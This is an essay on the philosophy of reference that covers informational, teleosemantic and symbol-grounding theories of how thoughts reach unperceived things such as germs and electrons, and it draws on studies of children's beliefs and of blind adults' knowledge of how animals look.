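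Children typically said that germs exist and were very sure of it. They also tended to believe in God and Santa Claus, but fewer were very sure, and they rejected monsters and flying pigs. Many who accepted germs admitted they did not know what germs look like. Since the children had seen neither germs nor monsters, Harris attributed the difference to what people had told them. He said children have "quite good antennae" for how far other people agree about something (Harvard Gazette, *Monsters, tooth fairies, God, and germs!*, 2004). *Imagination and Testimony in the Child's Construction of Reality* (Harris, Abarbanell and colleagues, 2007) reported four experiments in which children were again confident about both scientific things and special beings.

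Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. McLoughlin, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs about unobservable scientific and religious entities are transmitted*, note that children in most of the cultures studied are more confident about scientific than supernatural things. Views also differed within China, where Christian children were confident that religious entities exist and children from the secular majority were sceptical. In both groups, the children's views tended to follow their parents'.

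McLoughlin and colleagues also studied how parents convey confidence. They asked 25 American parents and their children, who were mostly five to seven years old, to rate how sure they were that germs, oxygen, electricity, God, heaven and angels exist. Each pair then discussed these things without a researcher leading the conversation. Parents expressed more uncertainty about the religious items than the scientific ones, and more often mentioned that people disagree about them. These cues correlated with the children's own judgements. The sample was small, and every parent who reported their education had been to college. The study also can't show that the parents' wording caused the children's beliefs, since parents who hedge may differ from other parents in other ways.

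Psychologists disagree about how much of this is due to testimony. Telli Davoodi and Jennifer Clegg argue in *When is cultural input central?* that what a culture teaches plays a central role in belief in supernatural things but a less critical one for natural things such as oxygen. Shaocong Ma, Harris and colleagues argue in *Scientific and religious beliefs are primarily shaped by testimony* (2024) that testimony predominates in both cases, because even experiences that seem direct often depend on what others have said. This second view is convincing for germs at least, since a child with a sore throat feels the effects of germs but has to be told that germs are the cause.

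These experiments are good evidence that people can come to believe firmly in a thing they have never perceived, without knowing what it looks like. They are not evidence for Kripke's account of reference, because the researchers measured whether children think that germs exist, and children who are very sure that the Tooth Fairy exists are still referring to nobody. The results do not count against descriptions either. When Silvia Guerrero, Ileana Enesco and Harris asked Spanish children to justify their beliefs, the children often appealed to what a thing is like or does. According to Patheos' *Children can tell the difference between science and religion* (2010), nearly all such answers about scientific things were causal, for example that germs cause disease, compared with 17 per cent of those about religious things. A child who knows that germs are the tiny things that make people ill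 already has a description that more or less fits them.

To tell the theories apart, we would need a child whose description of germs fits something else. Suppose a boy has heard only that germs are what makes milk go off in the sun, and he believes that heat does this. If he says "germs are a kind of heat", a descriptivist might say that he is talking about heat and that his statement is true. Kripke would say that he is wrong about germs, because he learned the word from people who use it for germs and meant to use it as they do.

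## Reference through information and function

Kripke's chain of speakers depends on their intentions to keep a name's reference, and an intention to refer to someone is already an inner state about that person. In *Mental Representation and Meaning*, a 1989 book chapter, the philosopher Robert Cummins quotes John Haugeland on this problem. The sound "horse" means a kind of animal because English speakers mean that animal by it. We cannot explain the meaning of their thoughts about horses in the same way, because the explanation would rely on thoughts that already have meaning. Cummins adds that imagining parts of the brain communicating with one another would not help, since those parts would need beliefs and intentions too.

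Infants and many animals also seem to represent things without having words for them. Several philosophers have therefore tried to explain reference through relations that could exist without any minds, such as the relation between smoke and fire. Some of their theories appeal to what an inner state varies with, some to its function, and some to both.

### Carrying information

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from how one event can indicate another. He defines a signal as carrying the information that something is so if, given the signal and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. If the doorbells in a neighbourhood ring only when a person presses the button, a ring carries the information that someone is at the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports his example in which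 people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, so a ring no longer carries that information.

A probability of 1 is a strict requirement, but it lets information pass through a long chain. Suppose we required only 0.95. If a photograph indicated a track with that probability, and the track indicated an electron with the same probability, the probability of an electron given the photograph could be as low as 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is below the threshold. If each probability is 1, the photograph also carries the information about the electron. Dretske called this the xerox principle, because a copy of a copy can carry the same information as the original. Any theory of this kind needs something like it to explain thoughts about electrons, which affect us only through long chains.

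A state usually carries many pieces of information. If it carries the information that a figure is square, it also carries the information that the figure is rectangular. Dretske identified a state's content with the most specific information it carries. But this leaves no room for error, since a state can carry the information that a dog is present only if a dog is present. To allow for error, Dretske applied the requirement only to the period when someone is learning a symbol. During that period, a teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger a child's symbol for dogs. If a fox triggers it later, the child has made a mistake.

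Jerry Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered the symbol during the training, if one had come by. The child might therefore have learned a symbol that means "dog or fox". We cannot reply that the teacher meant dogs, because the theory has to explain what it is to mean something. There is also no clear point at which learning ends. The problem is worse for electrons, since a teacher cannot bring one into the classroom and make sure that nothing else triggers the student's symbol.

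### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, first published in *Psychosemantics* (1987), doesn't need a special learning period. He observed that mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. A fox on a dark night triggers someone's symbol for dogs only because dogs trigger it and the fox looks like a dog. If dogs stopped triggering the symbol, foxes would stop too. But if the person learned to tell foxes from dogs, dogs would still trigger it.

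The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions. Slightly reworded, they say that a symbol refers to things of kind K if:

1. It is a law that Ks cause the symbol to occur.
2. If anything other than a K causes the symbol to occur, its power to do so depends on the law about Ks, and the law about Ks does not depend on that power.
3. This dependence holds at each moment, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

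The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at food and later at a bell that had accompanied food. The bell made the dogs salivate because of its association with food, but salivating is not a thought about food.

Fodor offered these conditions as sufficient for reference, not necessary, so symbols for numbers might refer in some other way. Because laws connect properties, there could be a law that unicorns would trigger the symbol for unicorns, even though no unicorns exist. Such laws don't help with Vulcan, because there are no laws about one particular planet. A defender could say that "Vulcan" abbreviates a description made of symbols for planets and orbits, but that would be descriptivism about this name.

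Cummins argues in *Covariance II*, another chapter of his book, that the asymmetry depends on how we imagine breaking each connection. Mice and shrews both trigger someone's symbol for mice because both look mousy. To make the shrew connection depend on the mouse connection, we suppose that a mousy look no longer triggers the symbol, so neither animal triggers it. To make the mouse connection independent of the shrew connection, we suppose that shrews no longer look mousy. If we imagined the same break in both cases, there would be no asymmetry. Cummins admits that Fodor could specify which break to imagine in each case, but he finds it hard to believe that a symbol means "mouse" because of such a complicated condition.

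Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a well-placed electrode could activate almost any pattern of neurons, whether or not dogs can activate it. If so, few actual symbols meet the second condition. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that we must ask whether the laws governing actual people's symbols depend on one another in the right way, so the theory can't be defended by applying it to imaginary thinkers whose symbols do meet the condition. That seems fair, since we want to know how our own symbols refer.

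### From a proton to a thought

Nobody can learn what protons look like, but Fodor thought that a symbol for them could still satisfy the first condition. Suppose a proton crosses a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave trails of droplets. Light from the droplets reaches a physicist, who notices how thick the trail is and which way it bends in a magnetic field. She remembers that protons leave trails like this and concludes that one has passed, so the proton has caused her symbol for protons to occur.

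The physicist needs a great deal of knowledge for this. In a passage that Cummins quotes, Fodor replied that a theory of content need not mention her knowledge. It is enough that something makes her symbol vary reliably with protons by responding to perceptible traces that protons cause. Another physicist who used a different instrument and held different beliefs about it would also be thinking of protons, and neither droplets nor instruments would be part of what their symbols mean.

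In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor treated experts as instruments too. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can ask a botanist, much as a chemist can use litmus paper to test whether a liquid is an acid. Putnam had explained such cases by deference, but Fodor held that the botanist only helps the person find out which trees are elms, and that the person's symbol does not mean "whatever botanists call elms".

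Eric Margolis's *How to Acquire a Concept* (1998) introduced the term "sustaining mechanism" for whatever keeps a symbol in the right relation to its referent. A physicist's mechanism may rely on a theory, and a layperson's on deference to experts. A child may rely on the typical look of dogs and a readiness to believe that something hidden makes an animal a dog. On this account, people can learn a concept without learning a definition, because they need only acquire a mechanism that works. Artiga (2012) notes that Prinz meant his account of perceptual concepts to combine Fodor's theory with Dretske's.

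Cummins thinks this approach is circular. Psychologists explain how we detect things by appealing to what our minds already represent. In the Ames room, for example, people misjudge each other's heights because their visual systems rely on the assumption that the room's corners are square. If stored representations explain why our symbols vary with things, we can't also explain representation by that variation. Fodor answered that we can identify the mechanism behind the variation without mentioning meaning, as whatever makes the symbol vary with protons. Cummins compared this to defining caloric as the stuff that increases in water when the water is heated, which identifies caloric without explaining what it is.

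The objection is serious for any theory that explains every symbol this way, but less serious for an account of the proton symbol alone, since the physicist's beliefs about droplets and magnets can use symbols that already refer. The circularity would be harmless if some symbols, perhaps those for edges or colours, varied with the world without depending on other symbols. Cummins doubts that such simple symbols would be enough to give us even a symbol for cats.

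### Whether beliefs bring descriptions back

A physicist's symbol may vary with protons only because of her beliefs about them, but Fodor denied that this brings back descriptivism. Stainton and Viger (2000) identify the central claim of his book *Concepts* as atomism, the view that having one concept never requires having any other. On this view, someone could think about protons without the concept of electric charge. Any of the physicist's beliefs could be replaced by another that keeps her symbol varying with protons, and the beliefs need not be true. A technician who believes that a detector lights up because protons are hot will still think of protons when they reach it.

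A case from physics helps to separate the two theories. In 1935 Hideki Yukawa predicted that a particle with about 200 times the electron's mass carries the force holding atomic nuclei together. Soon afterwards Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer found a particle of about that mass in cosmic rays. Physicists called it the mesotron, and many took it to be Yukawa's particle. In 1947 experiments showed that the mesotron barely interacts with nuclei, and Cecil Powell's group discovered another particle, the pion, which interacts with them strongly.

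The description "the particle that carries the nuclear force" fitted the pion, but the experimenters' symbol had varied with the particle in cosmic rays, now known as the muon. Physicists concluded that they had been wrong about the mesotron, not that they had been right about the pion, which favours the informational theory. But no particle had triggered Yukawa's own symbol in 1935, and it is still natural to say that he predicted the pion, seemingly because his description fitted it.

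Beliefs still affect reference on Fodor's view. If a physicist forgot how proton trails differ from those of other particles, her proton symbol would begin to vary with those particles as well. Her beliefs matter because they affect what she responds to, whereas a descriptivist holds that her symbol refers to whatever fits her beliefs. The two views usually assign the same referent, since people mostly find things using true beliefs about them.

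An informational theory has more trouble explaining how students' symbols refer than how physicists' symbols do. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) implies that a simple symbol for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members trigger it most efficiently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a symbol occurs in four of a thinker's six encounters with one kind, all three with a second and one of four with a third. On Rupert's theory, it refers to the second kind, although the first triggered it more often. The encyclopedia notes that the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a child think of pigs more reliably than real pigs do.

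Electrons are an extreme case of this. They are all around us but hardly ever make us think of them, while the printed word "electron" almost always does. Fodor's theory has a similar problem with a student who has only read about electrons. If electrons stopped affecting physicists' thoughts tomorrow, the word would still trigger the student's symbol for electrons. To save the theory, we would have to count the physicists and their books as part of the student's sustaining mechanism over a longer period, which would make history matter after all.

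### What a state is for

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on atmospheric pressure as well as temperature, so the same column could serve as a pressure gauge. The thermometer measures temperature because that is its function. A function also makes error possible. If someone fills a car's tank with water, the fuel gauge is wrong, because its function is to indicate fuel.

Teleosemantics applies this idea to minds. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of guiding action towards. Most proponents explain functions historically. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can't pump. Likewise, a state can have the function of indicating a dog when no dog is there.

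Ruth Millikan (1984) distinguished the producer of a representation from its consumer, the system that uses it. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), a chapter of the collection *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, Papineau applies the distinction to monkeys' alarm calls. The calling monkey is the producer, the monkey that responds is the consumer, and the consumer's behaviour determines what the call means. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the system that controls its tongue.

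Millikan's best-known example is the dance by which a honeybee directs others to flowers. The other bees fly in a direction that corresponds to the dance, and this behaviour helped past bees only when there were flowers in that direction. So the dance represents flowers in that direction. The bees also needed daylight and an absence of predators, but the dance does not represent these background conditions, because its angle does not vary with them. Millikan requires only that the dance was right often enough for the bees to benefit, whereas Dretske requires reliability.

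In Papineau's version, a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. A belief's content is then whatever must be true if the action it causes is to satisfy a desire. If hunger sends someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in it. In Karen Neander's version, a sensory state represents what selection favoured the system that produces it for responding to.

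In Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), an internal state can get its content in several ways. It may carry information about something, or it may belong to a set of states that shares the structure of what it represents, as a map does. Either way, the system must use this relation to perform a task, and evolution, learning or the system's own survival must help explain why it performs that task. Salay's *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them* (2021) criticises the commitment to internal representations on which such a theory rests.

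### The magnetic bacterium

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards to the north, so a bacterium swimming north along it leaves the surface water, where oxygen would kill it, and heads for the oxygen-poor mud below. Southern bacteria have reversed magnets and swim south, which also takes them down. The bacteria respond to the field and never sense how much oxygen lies ahead.

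Dretske introduced this example into the debate in 1986, noting that a southern bacterium released in the North Atlantic would swim up to its death. A bar magnet could draw a northern one upwards in the same way. Whether either bacterium has misrepresented anything depends on what its magnets represent. The table adds a third case, in which a bacterium swims down as usual into mud that someone has poisoned.

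| Possible content | Southern bacterium moved north | Bar magnet held nearby | Poisoned mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the local magnetic field | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Direction of the magnetic pole | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Direction of oxygen-poor water | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Direction of safety | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Appealing to function does not immediately settle what the magnets' alignment refers to, because the magnets helped past bacteria survive by lining up with the magnetic field and so leading them to oxygen-poor water.

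Part of the difficulty is the problem of distance. It arises even when someone sees a dog, because both the dog and the retinal image cause the resulting state. Appealing to selection does not solve the problem, because the state indicates dogs by way of retinal images, so if selection favoured it for indicating dogs, it also favoured it for indicating retinal images. The bacterium's case is slightly different, because the water does not cause the magnetic field, but we again have to choose between something close that the system responds to and something further away that it needs.

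Dretske suggested that an inner state is more plausibly about a distant thing when the creature has several ways of detecting that thing. For example, a bacterium might sense temperature as well as the magnetic field, and steer away from warm surface water. If one inner switch responds to either sense, it varies with the direction of oxygen-poor water, rather than with the field alone or temperature alone. Someone could still say that the switch represents "field or temperature". Dretske therefore required that the creature be able to learn new signs, so that no fixed list would cover them all. Barry Loewer replied that the list of signs is still complete once the creature dies.

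This proposal works well for physicists, whether or not it works for simple creatures. Physicists have detected electrons by tracks, glowing screens and clicking counters, and they keep inventing new ways. Across all these methods, their symbol varies with electrons rather than with any one of the effects. A student who knows electrons only from a textbook lacks this variety of connections.

Millikan chose oxygen-poor water as the content, because the system that makes the bacterium swim has no use for north as such and does its job only if the magnets point towards less oxygen. She also asked how else a tortoise could think that there is food in a certain direction, since nobody can see nutritiousness. Neander's theory favours the magnetic field, because the magnets have never responded to oxygen and so cannot have been selected for responding to it. For the case of the dog, she adds that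 selection favoured our response to the retinal image as a means of responding to the dog, and not the other way round.

Paul Pietroski objected to theories like Millikan's with a story about the kimu, imaginary creatures who cannot see colours until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents an absence of snorf, because that absence is what benefited the kimu. Pietroski thought it obviously represents red, and remarked that the kimu would happily join a crowd of snorf around a red flag. Millikan accepted that the state represents an absence of snorf.

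Neander's answer seems better for the kimu, and she argued that it also fits how scientists explain vision. But her theory covers only sensory states, so it cannot by itself explain thoughts about things that no sense responds to. The bacterium is a very simple example of reference to something unperceived if Millikan is right, but if Neander is right, it represents only the field, and such reference needs a more complicated mind.

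Indeterminacy is also a problem, because selection can favour a trait for a series of effects. In Neander's example, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen, which lets it climb higher, find better pasture and have more offspring. Each effect helped to spread the gene. Similarly, selection favoured a frog's visual system both for responding to small, dark, moving things and for getting the frog fed. Papineau accepts that nothing settles whether the frog represents small, dark, moving things or food, because frogs lack distinct beliefs and desires.

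Bergman (2021) distinguishes two problems for teleosemantics and sees little consensus on how to solve them. Simple versions tend to leave content indeterminate, while more elaborate ones tend to assign implausible content. For example, a frog gains nothing from eating an infected fly, so a theory based only on benefits might imply that the frog represents uninfected flies. Some indeterminacy may be harmless in frogs and bacteria, but not in a physicist, who can wonder whether an electron caused a spot on a screen and so must be able to think about one without the other.

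### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions depend on history, his brain states have no functions, so on most versions of teleosemantics he has no thoughts about anything, a conclusion many people find hard to believe.

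The Swampman example is more persuasive for some symbols than for others. Nearly everyone agrees that Swampman can't remember Davidson's wife, since he has never met her. It is just as reasonable to say that his word "Napoleon" doesn't refer to Napoleon, because no books or speakers connect him to Napoleon. It is much harder to deny that he notices the water around his feet. On Fodor's theory, which depends on present laws, he might be able to think about water at once. On Shea's theory, he couldn't do so until learning had begun to shape what he does, though that might not take long.

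Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with a second accident, in which a storm in a junkyard produces a copy of his old car, identical except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" does not move. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, yet we want to say it is broken. Millikan and Neander argued instead that Swampman is irrelevant to a theory of what representation really is, just as the liquid on Twin Earth is irrelevant to the chemistry of water. Something can look like a thinker without being one, as that liquid looks like water without being water. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because water's composition explains why it behaves as it does, whereas Swampman behaves like Davidson without sharing his history.

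Others have tried to explain reference through functions that don't depend on history. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that all such theories face a dilemma over the dispositions they require. A basic difficulty is that malfunctioning organs lack the dispositions that give healthy organs their functions.

The same disagreement appears on the online forum LessWrong. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* defends a version of teleosemantics in which Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can best understand them as optimised to match the world, much as we explain a grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. A contribution titled *Teleosemantics and Swampman* holds that his present arrangement of producers and consumers is enough to give his thoughts meaning. It concedes that many different consumers might fit the same process without a history, which was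 supposed to settle which consumer fixes the content.

### Symbols too new to have evolved

Natural selection has had no time to favour symbols for electrons, which people first thought about in the nineteenth century. Electrons also could not easily have played the part that flowers play for bees, because they have always been everywhere, so no ancestor did better by moving towards them.

Most proponents of teleosemantics reply that learning can also create functions. Millikan compares a new state to an octopus's camouflage. Evolution gave the octopus a mechanism for matching its skin to its surroundings. When it settles on gravel unlike any that octopuses have met before, its new pattern still has the function of matching that gravel. Similarly, an inherited capacity for learning faces can give someone a symbol whose function is to identify a particular new neighbour. Extending this account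 to electrons would require an inherited capacity whose function is to discover hidden causes. People plainly inherit a capacity that lets them discover such causes, but we can only guess whether evolution gave it that function.

A symbol can acquire a function more directly through learning by trial and error. Engineers who built early television sets had to steer a beam of electrons with magnets. If they were wrong about where the electrons would go, the picture blurred and they revised their ideas. They kept their symbol for electrons through these revisions partly because it helped them keep track of electrons, so it plausibly acquired that function.

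A student who says that electrons are positively charged usually gets her feedback from a lost mark rather than a blurred picture. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) raises a similar point about language models. He is replying to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who hold that training can give a model's states the function of carrying information about the world. Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals that selection shaped for feeding and fleeing, and loses it where selection rewards the right words.

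If the only problem is that words are what get rewarded, the argument also casts doubt on whether the student's symbol refers to electrons. One could reply that examiners reward certain words because those words are true, and that electrons make them true. But this reply makes the function of her symbol depend on the examiners' ability to refer to electrons, much as deference does.

Kim Sterelny thought that teleosemantics would face "appalling difficulties" if it tried to explain human beliefs and desires directly. He used it only for innate representations, which he took to be a fairly small part of our representations. On this view, evolution need not provide a symbol for electrons, because people can build one from simpler symbols or learn it by using them. That would explain why such a symbol can have content, if someone can explain how people build it.

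## Grounding symbols in perception by way of other symbols

If people build a symbol for electrons out of simpler symbols, the simpler ones must already refer to something. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) proposed that perception gives some symbols their referents and that people define the rest using those. A symbol's connection to perception and action is its sensorimotor grounding. On this view, a symbol for something nobody can perceive gets its grounding indirectly, through its definition.

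### The Chinese dictionary

Many cognitive scientists of the 1980s thought that the mind works like a computer program, by manipulating symbols according to rules. These rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols. A program can infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A", whatever the letters stand for. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle objected that a system could follow such rules without understanding anything. He imagined himself in a room, following instructions for answering Chinese messages with suitable strings of Chinese characters. People outside might take him for a Chinese speaker even though he understood no Chinese.

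Harnad gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters the learner doesn't understand. Someone who already speaks another language might work out some of it by using what they know about the world, as scholars have with ancient scripts. But Harnad thought nobody could learn a first language this way, even with all of Chinese literature to read as well.

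The words in a Chinese dictionary have referents because Chinese speakers use them to refer to things. Harnad worried that a computer's symbols likewise have meaning only through the people who interpret them, whereas our thoughts don't need an interpreter. Fodor and others replied that symbols get their meaning when something connects them to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right connection is almost the whole problem of explaining cognition, and that attaching a camera to a finished program would not solve it.

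### From horses to zebras

Harnad's solution starts from two human abilities. People can tell one horse from another and judge how alike two horses are. They can also identify a horse as a horse rather than a mule or a donkey.

Harnad suggested that people compare horses using iconic representations, which are inner copies of the patterns that horses cast on the retina. These copies don't work for identifying horses, because there are too many of them and they blend into the copies of patterns cast by mules and donkeys. For identification, he thought people need a categorical representation, which is a detector that responds only to the features of the pattern that distinguish horses from things we might confuse with them. Some detectors may be innate, but people must learn most of them, and Harnad thought a neural network could learn them if it received feedback on its guesses. The name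 that goes with such a detector is an elementary symbol.

People can then combine elementary symbols. Suppose someone has learned to identify horses and stripes by sight. They can now define a new symbol:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

In principle, this person could recognise a zebra on first seeing one. Harnad said that "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two symbols in its definition. He argued that some symbols must be elementary, but did not insist that "horse" is one of them.

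Iconic representations resemble horses, but Harnad thought they no more mean horses than the image in a camera does. He considered the link between a detector and horses unproblematic because it is purely causal. But a horse detector also responds to horse-shaped patterns on the retina and to many ponies and statues, so his account faces the same problems of distance and error as informational theories. There is a separate problem with the definition of "zebra", which also fits a horse painted with stripes.

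### How few words would be enough

Harnad's proposal raises the question of how many words someone would have to learn from experience before a dictionary could teach them all the others. Here is an invented dictionary with eight entries. We assume the reader already knows grammatical words such as "not", "what" and "with".

| Word | Definition | Words to know first |
|---|---|---|
| big | not small | small |
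| small | not big | big |
| eye | what we see with | see |
| light | what we see by | see |
| see | what an eye does in light | eye, light |
| dark | without light | light |
| speck | something small and dark | small, dark |
| germ | something too small to see | small, see |

We first remove "speck" and "germ", which don't help to define any other words. Without "speck", "dark" no longer helps to define anything, so we remove it too. Each of the five remaining words helps to define another. Anyone who knows these five can look up the other three.

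But a learner doesn't need to know all five in advance. "Big" and "small" form a circle, so the learner must get one of them from experience and can then look up the other. "See" forms one circle with "eye" and another with "light". Learning "see" from experience breaks both circles, while a learner who doesn't start with "see" must start with both "eye" and "light". The smallest sufficient sets therefore have two words, "see" and either "big" or "small". With "see" and "small", the learner can look up "eye", "light", "big" and "germ", then "dark", and finally "speck".

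The method is meant to explain how people learn words like "germ". Nobody can see a germ with the naked eye, but the word's definition uses only words that people can learn from experience. One limit is that the method counts a word as learned once the learner knows the words in its definition, even if the definition also fits other things. "Something too small to see" is true of atoms as well as germs, and a learner could easily confuse "what we see with" and "what we see by".

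Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, applied this method to four English dictionaries. They treated each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. They left out grammatical words, ignored word order and used only the most common meaning of each word. As in the toy example, they repeatedly removed words that defined no others, leaving what they called the Kernel. They then looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would break every circle of definitions.

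| Dictionary | Words analysed | Words in the Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

No known method finds the smallest set quickly for every network. The researchers found exact answers for the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries, but only near-optimal ones for the other two after several days of computing. Each dictionary also has a huge number of smallest sets, just as the toy dictionary has two. The Cambridge and Longman editors meant to define everything with about 2,000 simple words. They did not keep to this rule, but the results suggest that they could have used far fewer.

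Words in the Kernel are more common on average than other words, and people learn them at a younger age. We would expect this if people learn some words first and use them to learn the rest. But the differences are not large, and children may learn these words early simply because they hear them often.

The study shows how many words would be enough, but it doesn't show that people could learn those words through perception. In all four dictionaries, more than half of the smallest set came from the central part of the Kernel, whose words mostly define one another. On average, these words are no more concrete than words outside the Kernel, so many of them may be hard to learn by looking and pointing. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to combine learning from experience with learning from definitions throughout their lives. They think it almost certainly false that people learn one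 such set from experience and everything else from definitions, and insist only that some words must be learned from experience first.

Their most extreme example is the "peekaboo-unicorn", a horse with one horn that vanishes whenever anyone tries to observe it with their senses or an instrument. Nobody could learn this word from examples, but its definition is as well grounded as that of "apple". Like "Vulcan", the word has no referent, but it does have content, which grounding explains.

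### Reaching electrons and Napoleon

A student could learn "electron" in much the same way, as the name of a particle that is too small to see and makes a screen glow where it strikes. Harnad's proposal also fits with Lewis's method of defining theoretical terms. Lewis assumed that scientists begin with old terms that already refer, and Harnad offers an account of how some of these got their referents. Newman's and Putnam's arguments require us to reinterpret the whole vocabulary at once, which we can't do because perception, rather than description, fixes what the elementary symbols refer to.

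However, the dictionary method can't do everything Lewis's can, because it requires the learner to know every word in a definition beforehand. If a theory defines "electron" and "negative charge" by each other, the learner can't break the circle by perceiving either electrons or charge. Lewis's method avoids this problem by defining both terms at once. Building scientific symbols out of perceptual ones therefore requires his method or something like it. It also requires a symbol for causation, and Hume doubted that we ever perceive one thing causing another.

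The name "Napoleon" is harder to ground through other symbols, because Harnad's elementary symbols stand for categories, such as horses and striped things, and a description made only of general words may fit several people. For example, more than one general has made himself emperor and later lost his throne. We can rule out the others by mentioning France or Waterloo, but these are names too, and a reader who has been to neither place has to learn them from other people.

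Kripke's objections to descriptivism also apply here. The word "physicist" does not single out Feynman, however well perception grounds it, and a symbol built from false beliefs about Gödel could still refer to Schmidt. A chain of speakers could supply the right referent, but the symbol would then depend on the perceptions of people who met Gödel rather than the thinker's own.

In a note, Harnad discusses a related example of Kripke's. People might have given the name "gold" to some shiny yellow metal and later found that fool's gold looks the same, so they needed new ways to tell the two apart. All their first samples might even have been fool's gold. Harnad says that "gold" would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out, and that its original features were a good enough approximation to start with. But those features fitted fool's gold just as well, so something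 else must have made the word refer to gold. Harnad says he is interested here in how people come to know things, and his proposal better explains how they learn to recognise gold than what "gold" refers to.

### What blind people know about appearance

Locke thought that no explanation could make a person born blind understand colour. He suggested that such a person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow while supposing that yellow is a texture. Psychologists have since tested what blind people know about how things look.

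*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with another 35 sighted people online. Participants read animal names in print or Braille. They ordered animals by size and height, sorted 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and colour, chose the odd one out of three by shape, and said whether each animal has skin, scales, feathers or fur.

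The blind and sighted participants agreed about much of the animals' appearance, but less about their colour. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. The correlation between the two groups' sortings, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. For example, sighted people consistently grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, but blind participants did not.

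Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape and least about colour. Yet when the researchers asked the sighted participants to label their groups, the participants described colours briefly and in much the same words, but gave long and varied descriptions of shapes. If blind people learned such facts by remembering what sighted people tell them, such as that elephants are grey, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe, and so more about colour than shape.

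Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers. An animal's kind is a much poorer guide to its colour. The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 30 per cent said that elephants do, whereas nearly all the sighted participants chose skin. Presumably nobody had told the blind participants that hippos are furry, and they inferred it because most land mammals are. Most sighted participants picked the parrot when asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe was the odd one out by shape, while most blind participants picked the giraffe. Over half the blind participants also said that sharks have scales, as other fish do. Most sighted participants said skin, but sharks do have scales,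 which are too fine to see easily.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis thought that Kim and her colleagues had underestimated what people learn directly from talk. In *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition* (2019), they searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the animal's usual one. Speakers mention white elephants more often than grey ones, since there is little point in saying that an elephant is grey. If blind people learn from descriptions like these, we should expect them to be unsure about colour. Ostarek and colleagues added that people must learn what kind of animal something is, and that blind people probably learn this from talk.

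In *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied that blind participants still gave animals their usual colours more often than unusual ones. The participants must therefore do more than count which words occur together. For example, a listener can infer from "this crow is white" that most crows are not white.

In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, the psychologists Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan tested how much a simple program could learn from word patterns alone. They trained it to predict which words appear near one another, then measured how similar it made the words for different animals. These similarities partly matched people's judgements of the animals' shape, texture and colour, and captured much of how animals divide into kinds. But in *Inference is key to learning appearance from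 language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) pointed out that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the program, which made mistakes that no participant made, such as attributing feathers to goldfish.

The dispute over colour weakens the original argument against learning from descriptions, but the participants' mistaken belief that hippos have fur is still good evidence of inference. They probably learned from talk that hippos are mammals, and they inferred the fur. When an answer was correct, such as that pigeons have feathers, we can't tell from the experiment whether participants inferred it or learned it from talk. Animals may also be an unusually hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a study of the gestures people make for objects and the features they list, found that blind and sighted people differ more over animals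 than over other things.

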